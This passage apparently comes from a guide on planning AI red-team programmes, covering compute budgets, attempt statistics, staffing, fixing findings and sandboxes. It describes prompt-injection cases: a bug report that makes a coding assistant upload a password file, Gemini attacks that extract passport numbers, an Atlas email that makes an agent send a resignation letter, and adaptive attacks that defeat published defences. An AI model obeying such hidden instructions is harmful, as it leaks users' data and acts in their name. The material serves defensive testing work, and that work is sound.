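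Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it did not. A red team should consider whether its attacker would have similar feedback. Someone who asks for malware can run it to see whether it works, but someone who asks for a laboratory protocol may have no quick way to check it.

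These results measure ability, not how often a model's refusals fail. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. On most of the benchmarks, the solve rate without feedback fell when they scored only the first or last submission. FrontierMath contributed just 12 problems, and the gains on them differed widely between models.

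Irregular suggests choosing a token limit by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Say a team makes 100 attempts at each of three limits:

| Token limit | Cost of 100 attempts | Successes | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | $100 | 2 | $50 |
| 20 million | $400 | 20 | $20 |
| 100 million | $2,000 | 25 | $80 |

A limit of 20 million tokens has the lowest cost per success, so a criminal on a budget might choose it. But a red team that stopped there would miss five successes that a richer attacker could get. For dangerous abilities, the team should keep raising the limit until the number of tasks solved stops growing, or report that the number was still growing. AISI is working on a similar rule, which it calls a "minimum informative budget".

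### How many attempts a test needs

Let p be the probability that one attempt makes the assistant fail. It gets through one attempt safely with probability 1 − p, and through n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the team sees at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This reaches 95% when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so the team needs about 3/p attempts.

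The same formula works in reverse. If n attempts produce no failures, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, hence the 1% figure for 300 clean attempts.

This calculation is for a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. The eight risk areas might include malware, hidden instructions and leaks of private files. The six checkpoints are those from weeks 6, 10, 15, 20 and 22, plus the first update after release.

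| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 3 / 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Tokens | 30,000 × 50,000 | 1.5 billion |
| One risk area at one checkpoint | 1,500 million tokens at $20 per million | $30,000 |
| Eight risk areas | × 8 | $240,000 |
| Six checkpoints | × 6 | $1.44 million |

The team can reduce this cost by testing early checkpoints less precisely, because engineers will change them anyway. If it looks only for failures that occur at least once in 1,000 attempts at the first four checkpoints, each risk area needs 3,000 attempts per checkpoint, which cost $3,000. The four early rounds then cost $96,000 and the last two $480,000, for a total of $576,000.

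A red team can also save compute by stopping a test once it finds a failure. A failure that occurs in 1 in 100 attempts takes 100 attempts to find on average, which cost $100. If engineers then fix the flaw, the savings are lost, because showing that the new failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes another 30,000 attempts. Access to log-probabilities can cut the number of attempts much further for some kinds of failure.

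Long agent runs need a different standard. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Running 30,000 of them for one risk area at one checkpoint would therefore cost about $300,000. A team might instead do 300 runs, for a total of about $3,000, and report that it can only rule out failure rates above 1%.

### When attempts resemble each other

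Few teams will write 30,000 different scenarios. It's easier to write 300, such as one in which an invoice contains a hidden instruction, and have a program make 100 variations of each. But an assistant that resists the instruction in one version of the invoice will probably resist it in the next, so each extra variation adds less information than a new scenario would.

To see how much less, suppose that there are m attempts per scenario, that the result of each has variance v, and that any two results from the same scenario have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is mv + m(m − 1)ρv. With independent attempts it would be mv. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the team must increase the number of attempts to get the same precision, which statisticians call the design effect:

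1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The team needs about 178,500 attempts instead of 30,000, which raises the budget from $1.44 million to almost $8.6 million.

The factor of 5.95 applies to estimating a failure rate. If the team only wants to see at least one failure, 5.95 is close to the worst case. The beta-binomial distribution, a common model for clustered results, gives a factor of about 2.8 with the same inputs. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and the team should replace it with a figure from its own earlier rounds.

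Writing more scenarios reduces the problem but takes staff time. The next table covers one risk area at one checkpoint, with compute at $1 per attempt and staff time at $20 to write and check each scenario.

| Attempts per scenario | Attempts needed | Scenarios | Compute | Staff time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 | $630,000 |
| 10 | 43,500 | 4,350 | $43,500 | $87,000 | $130,500 |
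| 20 | 58,500 | 2,925 | $58,500 | $58,500 | $117,000 |
| 100 | 178,500 | 1,785 | $178,500 | $35,700 | $214,200 |

The most cost-effective number of attempts per scenario is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where c is the cost of a scenario divided by the cost of an attempt. Here that is √(20 × 19), or about 19.5. If the team can reuse scenarios at later checkpoints, each scenario effectively costs less, so the team should write more scenarios and repeat each one less often.

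A fuller compute budget for the coding assistant, with 20 attempts per scenario, might look like this:

| Item | Compute cost |
| --- | --- |
| Short attacks: $576,000 × 1.95 | $1,123,200 |
| Reruns after 10 fixes: 10 × $58,500 | $585,000 |
| Long agent runs: 300 in each of 8 areas, at 2 checkpoints, for $10 each | $48,000 |
| Fine-tuning for elicitation, and tests of the resulting copies | $50,000 |
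| Monitoring: 20% of the above | $361,240 |
| Total | about $2.2 million |

Reruns account for almost a third of the cost before monitoring. A company that budgets only for planned rounds will run out of compute when engineers start fixing the problems those rounds found.

### List prices and scarce chips

The $20 per million tokens in these examples may be far too high or too low. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an estimate of $12,500 for a run of 100 million tokens with Mythos Preview. This estimate priced every token at $125 per million, the rate for text the model writes, although text it reads costs $25. AISI later published an actual cost of roughly $85 for a run of this length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, or about $0.85 per million tokens. Mythos is a more expensive model, but that explains only part of the gap. An agent also rereads much of its earlier work at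 every step, and providers usually heavily discount text the model has just processed. Short attacks that each start with new text benefit less from this discount.

A developer that tests its own model uses chips it has already bought or rented, so it gives up other uses of those chips rather than paying the list price.

For example, a late round of short attacks on the coding assistant takes 8 × 58,500 attempts, which use 23.4 billion tokens. If one chip processes 5 million tokens an hour, the round needs 4,680 chip-hours, or 200 chips for about a day. Those tokens would cost $468,000 at list price, but renting the chips at $3 an hour would cost about $14,000. If the chips would otherwise sit idle overnight, the true cost is lower still. If using them delays a training run that the launch depends on, the true cost could easily be more than $468,000.

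The request should state the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the dates, because a finance department can approve $468,000 in January without anyone setting aside 200 chips in week 22.

The largest developers can afford these tests. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The $2.2 million budget above would be about 0.02% of that. A start-up that adapts someone else's model can't spend this much, but it might test two risk areas for failure rates of 1 in 1,000, which would cost about $6,000 per round before allowing for correlation.

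### What outside testers can afford

Outside testers have less control over their compute. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that researchers often shared one rate-limited connection to a model with other testers, so they quickly reached their usage caps. Some said they now had days instead of weeks to test. Even the best outside access that several large developers reported to the Future of Life Institute had a cap on queries.

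Making 30,000 attempts in each of eight risk areas uses 12 billion tokens in total, which takes 100 hours at a limit of 2 million tokens a minute. If three organisations share that limit equally and each makes all the attempts, each needs 12.5 days, which is longer than many of them get.

Good test material can cost as much as the compute. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would attack serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said his team would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One developer dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet, which would mean letting it probe systems without their owners' consent.

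Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testing periods are short and access is limited because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Axios relies on a handful of interviews and doesn't show how many testers have these problems, but the complaints about time are consistent with the testing periods that Chen collected.

Government institutes have more resources. AISI lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of British public computing. That money covers research on many risks and models from several companies, so it doesn't show how much one red team needs. It is also small compared with what developers spend. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends more than £66 million on compute in about a day. AISI's access to public computers also does not help much with a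 closed model that runs only on its developer's chips.

### Ways to allot compute

A company can give its red team a fixed share of all its compute, say 0.1%. This share is simple to announce and grows with the company, but a red team's compute needs rise and fall. In the example, short attacks and reruns before release take about 12,400 chip-hours, or 477 a week if the company spreads them evenly over the 26 weeks. At that rate, the 4,680 chip-hours for the week-22 round would take almost ten weeks to accumulate.

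A reserved pool gives the red team a set number of chip-hours on particular dates. This suits planned rounds, and nobody has to argue for the time again when the date comes. If a checkpoint arrives late, some chips will sit idle and other departments will notice. The red team can lend out the idle chips, as long as the borrower's jobs stop automatically when the team wants the chips back.

A request queue works better for unexpected needs, because the team asks for compute as they arise. But every request competes with training and product work, and the person who decides may be responsible for both. Each refusal can also look reasonable on its own, even if repeated refusals mean a test is never run.

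Giving red-team jobs priority at set stages avoids leaving chips idle. In weeks 22 to 25, for instance, these jobs might run ahead of everything except customer-facing services. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it moved workloads into more secure research environments after the Hugging Face incident and put safety and alignment work first. This works only if the scheduling software enforces the priority and other teams can't label their own jobs as urgent.

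A sensible approach combines a reserved pool of compute for the planned rounds and reruns, priority access before internal deployment and release, and a queue for everything else. Unanswered requests would go to the executive sponsor.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-documented dispute over compute for safety began on 5 July 2023 with OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*. The company promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and announced a new team for this work, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Red teaming was at most a small part of the research covered by the pledge. The plan did include a related idea, training misaligned models on purpose to check whether the team's methods caught them.

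OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20%. The team was allocated compute in the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. It could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but these sources said senior managers routinely refused. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

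One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still have been on schedule.

Kahn's sources also said that the team had depended on Sutskever to win arguments about compute, because no one else on it had enough influence. He stopped working at OpenAI after taking part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the sources thought the compute shortage then got worse, but one disagreed and said it had existed from the start.

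It is less clear that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The announcement said many teams would contribute to the work, so compute used elsewhere in the company might have counted. The four years also don't end until July 2027. But no outsider could check, because OpenAI named nobody to verify the total and published no running count.

Altman restated the commitment on 1 August 2024. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reproduces his post, which refers to "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes this as reaffirming the pledge, but the terms had changed:

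| | July 2023 | August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of what? | Compute secured by that date | "The computing resources" |
| For what? | Aligning superintelligence | Safety efforts across the company |
| Over what period? | Four years | Not stated |
| Who verifies it? | Not stated | Not stated |

The first two changes have opposite effects. If a company has 100,000 chips when it makes a promise and 500,000 two years later, 20% of the original number is only 4% of the new one, so Altman's version could require much more compute. But "safety efforts" could also include content filters and account monitoring that the company would have paid for anyway, which makes 20% easier to reach. Windows Central's summary added to the confusion by changing "at least" to "up to".

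A red team can avoid these arguments with a narrower promise. For example, the company might commit to 12,400 chip-hours on a named type of chip between week 1 and week 26, with 4,680 of them available from the first day of week 22. The promise would not cover monitoring or safety research. Each month, someone outside the research department would tell the sponsor and a board committee how many hours the team requested, received and used.

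### Figures from 2026

Developers have begun to publish some numbers on safety compute, but none appears to have published one for red teaming alone.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic called the figure conservative because when work advanced safety and capability equally, it was counted as capability work. The figure excludes compute used to serve customers, so safety research took up less than 6% of the company's total compute. One week in July may also not be representative of the rest of the year.

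News reports give incompatible accounts of a second number, 12%. The Indian Express reports that 12% of the compute for research done by AI itself went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

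OpenAI's figure for 2026 is also 20%, but it is unrelated to the old pledge. It means that monitoring adds compute equal to 20% of the inference compute (the compute for running models) that OpenAI monitors. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that this is not 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. If inference were half of a company's compute and the company monitored half of that, monitoring would add 5% to its total compute. The real percentage is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes.

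A shared method of counting would make such figures comparable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record all its compute in a database, with the chip-hours, user, model and type of work for every job, and publish the totals. They designed the proposal to verify a slowdown in AI development. They argue that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

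Even an accurate audit of this kind might not show whether a red team received its compute, because a budget of 0.02% would be lost in rounding. The database would still be useful inside the company if red teaming had its own category. The sponsor could then see in week 23 that the team had received 2,000 of its 4,680 chip-hours, while there was still time to get the rest.

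## Staffing the team and getting findings fixed

Even if the red team receives all the chip-hours the company promised for week 22, it still needs people to invent attacks worth running and to judge whether the assistant's instructions for making a toxin would work. Engineers then have to fix the flaws the team finds before the launch in week 26.

### Which skills to employ and which to hire

| Skill | What the person does | Employ or hire? |
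| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack research | Invents attacks and adapts them when engineers change a safeguard | Employ |
| Software engineering | Builds automated attackers, logs and regression tests | Employ |
| Statistics | Works out how many attempts a test needs and whether two versions really differ | Employ, or share with the research department |
| Programme management | Books models, chips and people, and chases unanswered findings | Employ |
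| Subject knowledge | Judges whether an answer about viruses, medicines or self-harm could hurt someone | Mostly hire by the round |

The company should employ the people whose knowledge builds up from one round to the next. An attack researcher who has spent a year on the coding assistant knows which filters are weak. A virologist may have only three weeks of work a year on the same product, and she would lose touch with laboratory practice if she left her other job.

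Large companies mix the two. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company worked over the past year with ten outside firms that have general red-teaming skills, and with eight firms and government institutes that know about biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It is now building a network of outside red teamers, including regional specialists, with 18 universities on six continents.

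Google divides its own red teamers by subject. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it describes an AI Red Team that uses intelligence about real hackers to imitate them, and a Content Adversarial Red Team that looks for harmful output.

The biosecurity experts who tested Anthropic's models in 2023 first had to learn from its staff how to get past refusals, so the schedule should include a few days of training for hired experts before each round.

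### What people still do

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of a large company's red team. Bullwinkel and colleagues work at Microsoft, whose AI Red Team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The team now relies heavily on PyRIT, a program it wrote that produces variations of an attack, runs conversations automatically and grades the answers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider people essential for several jobs.

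A language model can grade simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable on specialised answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. The team brought in experts when neither its own members nor a model could assess the risk.

Another is understanding what counts as harm in a particular culture. Microsoft trained its Phi-3.5 models to refuse harmful requests only in English, and the team tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The refusals carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. It is still unclear whether they would carry over to languages with much less training data. A translated test can also miss an insult that exists only in the target language.

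People also have to imagine how a reply would make someone feel. The team played users who had lost a relative or were thinking about harming themselves, and worked with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for judging the chatbot's answers. Finally, people choose which risks to test and work out how to combine several small weaknesses into one serious attack.

Automation has improved since Microsoft's team wrote this in January 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI had an automated attacker that found strategies its human red teamers had missed. Google has security researchers write a varied set of attacks on Chrome's AI agent, and language models then expand the set, according to its February 2026 progress report. A new team should probably automate the search for variations early so its people can spend their time on new ideas, expert judgement and deciding what to test.

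### How large a team

Microsoft and Google publish how many tests they run, but not how many red teamers they employ. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025. Google's content team alone completed over 350 exercises in 2025. Neither company defines what counts as one operation or exercise, so Google's count may be higher only because its exercises are shorter.

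The closest figure to a red team headcount is for a much larger group. The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024) covers everyone at Microsoft who worked on responsible AI, more than half of them full-time.

Even Microsoft's red team tests only a small share of the company's products. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The red team runs just over 100 operations a year, each covering one or two products, so it could attack perhaps one in twenty of those reviewed. It concentrates on new and high-impact technology, and product teams assess the rest themselves using central guidance and tools.

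A company can estimate the size it needs from its test schedule. The coding assistant has eight risk areas and five checkpoints before release, which makes 40 tests. If each takes a red teamer two weeks, the team needs 80 person-weeks. Leave, training, reproducing findings and retesting fixes might take up 10 of each person's 26 weeks, which leaves 16 for new attacks. The company therefore needs five attack researchers. (These inputs are made up, as are the costs below.)

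### Costs besides compute

With two software engineers, a statistician and a programme manager, the team has nine members. Its budget for the 26 weeks might look like this:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 9 people × $175,000 for half a year | $1,575,000 |
| Outside experts | 6 people × 40 hours × 3 rounds × $250 | $180,000 |
| Bounties | 30 awards × $5,000 | $150,000 |
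| Locked room and separate computers | | $100,000 |
| Software licences, test accounts and translation | | $60,000 |
| Counselling | 9 people × 12 sessions × $200 | $21,600 |
| Total | | about $2.1 million |

This is close to the $2.2 million compute budget at list prices. A developer with its own chips will probably spend more on people than on compute.

Bounties are the hardest cost to predict, because the company pays for each valid finding and doesn't know how many will arrive. It can cap monthly payments, but it should announce the cap. Someone who finds a serious flaw after the money has run out may publish it instead of reporting it. The company also needs staff to read the submissions, most of which may be duplicates or mistakes.

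Red teamers use a locked room for work with helpful-only models and dangerous answers. Hired experts may have to travel to it, which adds to their fees.

### Looking after the staff

A red teamer who tests an image generator may look at hundreds of violent pictures in a week. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that red teams need mental health resources and procedures for stepping away from disturbing material when necessary. Most companies in the Chinese interview study offered no formal support of this kind.

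Some protections for people who review disturbing material require few resources. Software can blur images or show them in greyscale until someone needs the detail. A classifier can sort the obvious cases so people look only at the doubtful ones. The team can also limit this work to two hours a day and share it out by agreement, instead of leaving it to whoever objects least.

Anyone on the team should be able to refuse to work on a subject without giving a reason, and the refusal should not affect their pay or promotion. Counsellors should not report to the team's manager. Contractors need the same care, because a company that hires people for one round of testing at a time may otherwise give them no support after distressing work.

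These protections reduce the time available for attacks. If a two-hour limit makes a test take three weeks instead of one, the programme manager has to schedule three weeks, or red teamers will feel pressure to ignore the limit.

### The path of one finding

In week 15, a red teamer hides an instruction in a bug report. When a programmer asks the coding assistant to summarise the report, the assistant uploads the programmer's password file to a stranger's website. The finding then goes through seven steps.

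**1. Reproducing the finding.** A second red teamer runs the same attack 50 times on the same checkpoint, with the same tools and permissions, and it works 18 times. The true success rate is probably between 24% and 50%. She saves the transcripts and removes parts of the attack one at a time to see which ones matter.

**2. The red team rates the finding's severity.** It considers what an attacker gains, what access he needs, how often the attack works and whether monitoring detects it. Here the attacker gets passwords, needs only to file a bug report, succeeds about a third of the time and sets off no alarm, so the finding gets the highest rating. Microsoft uses a common scale, its "bug bar", for both security flaws and harmful content. A scale like this stops people from arguing each time about what "serious" means. The red team should set the rating before anyone discusses how hard the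 flaw will be to fix, because people are tempted to call a flaw minor when fixing it is difficult.

**3. Assigning an owner.** One engineer becomes responsible for the finding, even if several people work on the repair. If the finding belongs to "the platform team", everyone on that team can assume that someone else is handling it.

**4. Choose a fix.** The owner has four main options:

| Fix | In the example | Likely time | Main weakness |
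| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw a permission | The assistant can no longer upload files | Hours | Customers lose a feature |
| Add a filter | A classifier blocks bug reports that contain instructions to the assistant | Days | Attackers reword the instruction |
| Change the product | The programmer has to approve each upload | One or two weeks | People approve requests without reading them |
| Change the training data | The model practises ignoring instructions in files it reads | Weeks | The lesson may not carry over to other tools |

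The owner can combine them. She might switch off uploads that afternoon and restore them two weeks later with an approval step, while colleagues prepare new training data.

Microsoft's red team describes attacking an AI service that processed videos using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. A specially made file could make the service contact the company's internal systems. The flaw was in FFmpeg, not the model, so more training data would not have helped. Engineers updated FFmpeg to remove the flaw and moved it into an isolated environment without network access to limit the damage from the next one.

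**5. Retest with new attacks.** Suppose engineers try the filter first. The original attack now fails in all 50 attempts. But a red teamer who knows how the filter works then hides the instruction in a code comment, and this version succeeds in 11 of 50 attempts. The finding stays open until the engineers add the approval step and 300 new attacks all fail.

Retesters should also check that the repair hasn't broken something else. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that fixes can introduce new risks. For example, an approval window that displays the file's contents could reveal passwords to anyone who can see the programmer's screen.

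**6. The team adds a regression test.** They save both attacks and run each 50 times on every later version. If a change brought the flaw back so that an attack succeeded 5% of the time, 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Microsoft's RAMPART tool turns red-team findings into repeatable tests, according to SecurityBrief.

Only the red team can mark a finding as fixed, because the engineer who wrote the repair wants it to have worked. If the repair isn't good enough and the company wants to launch anyway, a named executive has to accept the remaining risk in writing.

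### Why the old attack is not enough

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of how repeating old attacks can mislead a company. It describes attacks on past, current and future versions of the Gemini models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email. In these attacks, the instructions told the model to send the attacker private information from the user's conversation.

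The researchers turned successful attacks into training data in three steps:

1. They wrote many realistic conversations in which the model used tools such as email and calendars.
2. Automated attackers produced hidden instructions that worked, and a further program expanded these into thousands of variations.
3. For each successful attack, the researchers generated a reply in which the model ignored the hidden instruction and did what the user had asked. They filtered out bad replies and trained the model on the rest.

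Gemini's developers used this process while building Gemini 2.5, then tested the model on 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for its predecessor, Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, so the fix appears to have worked very well.

But the attackers did much better when they could adapt to the new model. The next table shows how often each method's best attack got the two models to reveal a passport number. Actor-Critic uses one model to suggest hidden instructions and another to criticise them. TAP generates many versions of an instruction and drops the weak ones. Beam Search adds random-looking text and keeps whatever helps.

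| Where the instruction was hidden | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training lowered attack success rates by 47 percentage points on average, but it made hardly any difference against TAP in the calendar. Shi and colleagues conclude that if they had used only the old attacks, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The two sets of tests covered different tools, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% doesn't come entirely from adaptation.

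The researchers had deliberately left the calendar tool out of the training data. Without that held-out test, they would have seen only that TAP's success rate fell by almost half in email, and might have expected the same elsewhere. A red team can do something similar by keeping perhaps a fifth of its attacks secret from the engineers who write the training data and using them only for retests.

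Published defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence, spotlighting, marks which text the model should trust. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an adapted automated attack succeeded over 95%. People also broke it 265 times in a competition with more than 500 participants.

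Still, a defence that fails alone can be useful alongside others. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately and gave the attackers plenty of computing power. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside filters and limits on what a hijacked system can do. In the Gemini tests, warning the model not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success in the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning has a drawback, since users sometimes want the model to share their information. If the 6.2% rate carried over to real use, an attacker who reached 1,000 users would still succeed with about 62 of them.

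Old attacks are still worth running after a repair. Shi and colleagues also tested three attack methods against eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks tailored to the defence did at least as well as attacks designed for the undefended model. In the other eight, the untailored attacks did better, perhaps because the defence gave confusing feedback to the program adapting the attacks. A retest should therefore include the original attack, variations of it, and new attacks by someone who knows about the repair.

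### OpenAI's repeated attacks on Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company repeats this process on a product that people already use. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and read pages for the user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model proposes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would react. It can revise the instruction and try again several times before choosing a final version. It also has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders, so it should learn faster than a real attacker could.

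In one demonstration, the attacking model put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

When the attacking model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it. One round of this training produced a new version of the agent, which the company had released to all Atlas users by 22 December 2025. Engineers also study the successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, for example in monitoring or the agent's safety instructions. OpenAI can feed attacks by real criminals into the same process.

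Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying the company was investing heavily in automated red teaming and "rapid response loops". But OpenAI doesn't give success rates before and after the update or say how long the repair took. Its account shows that a company can turn a finding into a released fix, but not how much safer the fix made Atlas. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely to be fully "solved", so it will need attackers and engineers for as long as it offers the agent.

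### When findings arrive faster than fixes

Suppose that from week 10, the red team reports 12 findings a week and engineers fix eight. The backlog grows by four a week, so by week 20 there are 40 open findings. If engineers work through them in order, a new finding waits 40/8 = 5 weeks. They therefore don't fix a flaw reported in week 20 until week 25, one week before launch.

Engineers would have to fix 12 findings a week, up from eight, just to stop the backlog from growing. To also clear the 40 old findings in another ten weeks, they would need to fix 16 a week.

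This assumes that every fix works. If a quarter fail the retest, eight attempts a week close only six findings, and 60 are open after ten weeks. Engineers would need to attempt 16 fixes a week to close 12.

Engineers need some spare capacity because findings don't arrive evenly. In a standard queueing model with one team, a single queue, and random arrivals and repair times, the average number of open findings is 12/(c − 12) if an average of 12 arrive each week and the team can fix c. That gives 12 open findings with a capacity of 13 a week, but only six with a capacity of 14. With a capacity of 12, the average grows without limit because the engineers have no spare time to catch up after a bad week.

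If an average fix takes three working days, fixing eight findings a week takes about five engineers, and fixing 12 takes about seven. Two more engineers for half a year would cost roughly $350,000 at the salaries above. A company that pays for a larger red team without budgeting for more repairs will mostly get a longer list of unfixed findings.

Several findings often have the same cause, so engineers can shorten the queue more cheaply by fixing that cause. One change to the way the assistant handles files might close five findings. Engineers can also repair the most severe findings first. If only three of the 12 findings each week are severe, they can fix those immediately, and the 40 findings left over will be less urgent.

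Minor findings can become serious in combination, though, as CAISI discovered with two apparently useless flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Once a month, a red teamer should check the open findings for any that an attacker could use together.

When the queue gets too long, the red team can spend a week helping with repairs and retests instead of looking for new flaws. Managers should not ask it to report fewer findings, because that would shorten the queue without making the assistant safer. For the same reason, the executive sponsor should see how many severe findings are open and how old the oldest one is, as well as how many the engineers have closed.

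### Who does the repairs

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This keeps the red team's job simple and leaves repairs to the people who know the code. It works as long as the product teams set aside time for repairs.

A company can arrange that time by assigning engineers to the red team or by keeping product-team engineers on call.

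Engineers assigned to fix findings have no product deadlines to distract them, so the company knows how many repairs to expect. They also get better at the work. However, they have less to do when there are few findings, and they gradually lose touch with code that other people change every day. Product engineers may also come to see safety as somebody else's job.

An engineer on call knows the code and will have to maintain the repair. But she is likely to be busiest in the weeks before a launch, when the red team reports the most findings. If her manager judges her on features delivered, she will put off fixing them.

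For the coding assistant, two assigned engineers could handle the quick repairs, such as changes to filters and permissions, and turn findings into regression tests. The training team and each product team would provide an on-call engineer for all other repairs, and from week 10 onwards that engineer would reserve two days a week for findings. The engineer can use those days for other work if there are no findings. If the product team wants the days back while severe findings are open, it has to ask the sponsor.

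Microsoft also has responsible AI "champions" in its product groups, who help colleagues apply the company's rules. A champion could tell the red team who owns a piece of code, which can otherwise take days to find out in a large company.

### Keeping the attackers sharp

Red teamers who work closely with engineers get their findings fixed faster, but the Chinese interviews suggest that familiarity can make them worse attackers. They may also test a repair less rigorously when they are friendly with the engineer who made it.

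Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless suggest that purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together continuously, may make a system more expensive to attack than a single round of red teaming would. They offer no measurements, but the Gemini results fit the idea, since the attackers adapted quickly to each defence and their successful attacks went straight into training.

Rotating staff reduces the risk that red teamers become too familiar with the product they test. The company could move one of the five attack researchers to a different product every six months and bring in someone new. It could also lend the red team a product engineer for three months at a time. She would learn how to attack and take that knowledge back to her old team. While on loan, she shouldn't test code she wrote or judge colleagues who will later review her work.

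Rotating people too quickly would lose the knowledge that makes a standing team valuable. With one change every six months, it takes two and a half years to replace all five researchers, so most of the team will remember the last few rounds. Written records and regression tests preserve some of what departing researchers knew.

Outside testers bring ideas that nobody in the company has had. The competition that broke spotlighting 265 times had hundreds of participants, far more than any company would employ for one product. Google invites outsiders to live hacking events for its AI systems. The coding assistant's team could bring in two outsiders for the week-22 round and withhold the list of earlier attacks until they finish. If they find a serious flaw that the standing team missed, the team should work out why before the next round and change its attacks or members accordingly.

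## Building test environments that contain the model

The outsiders who join the week-22 round will attack a coding assistant that can run programs and send email. If an attack works, the assistant may send someone's files to a stranger. The company therefore needs a sandbox, an isolated set of computers where attacks can succeed without affecting anyone outside it.

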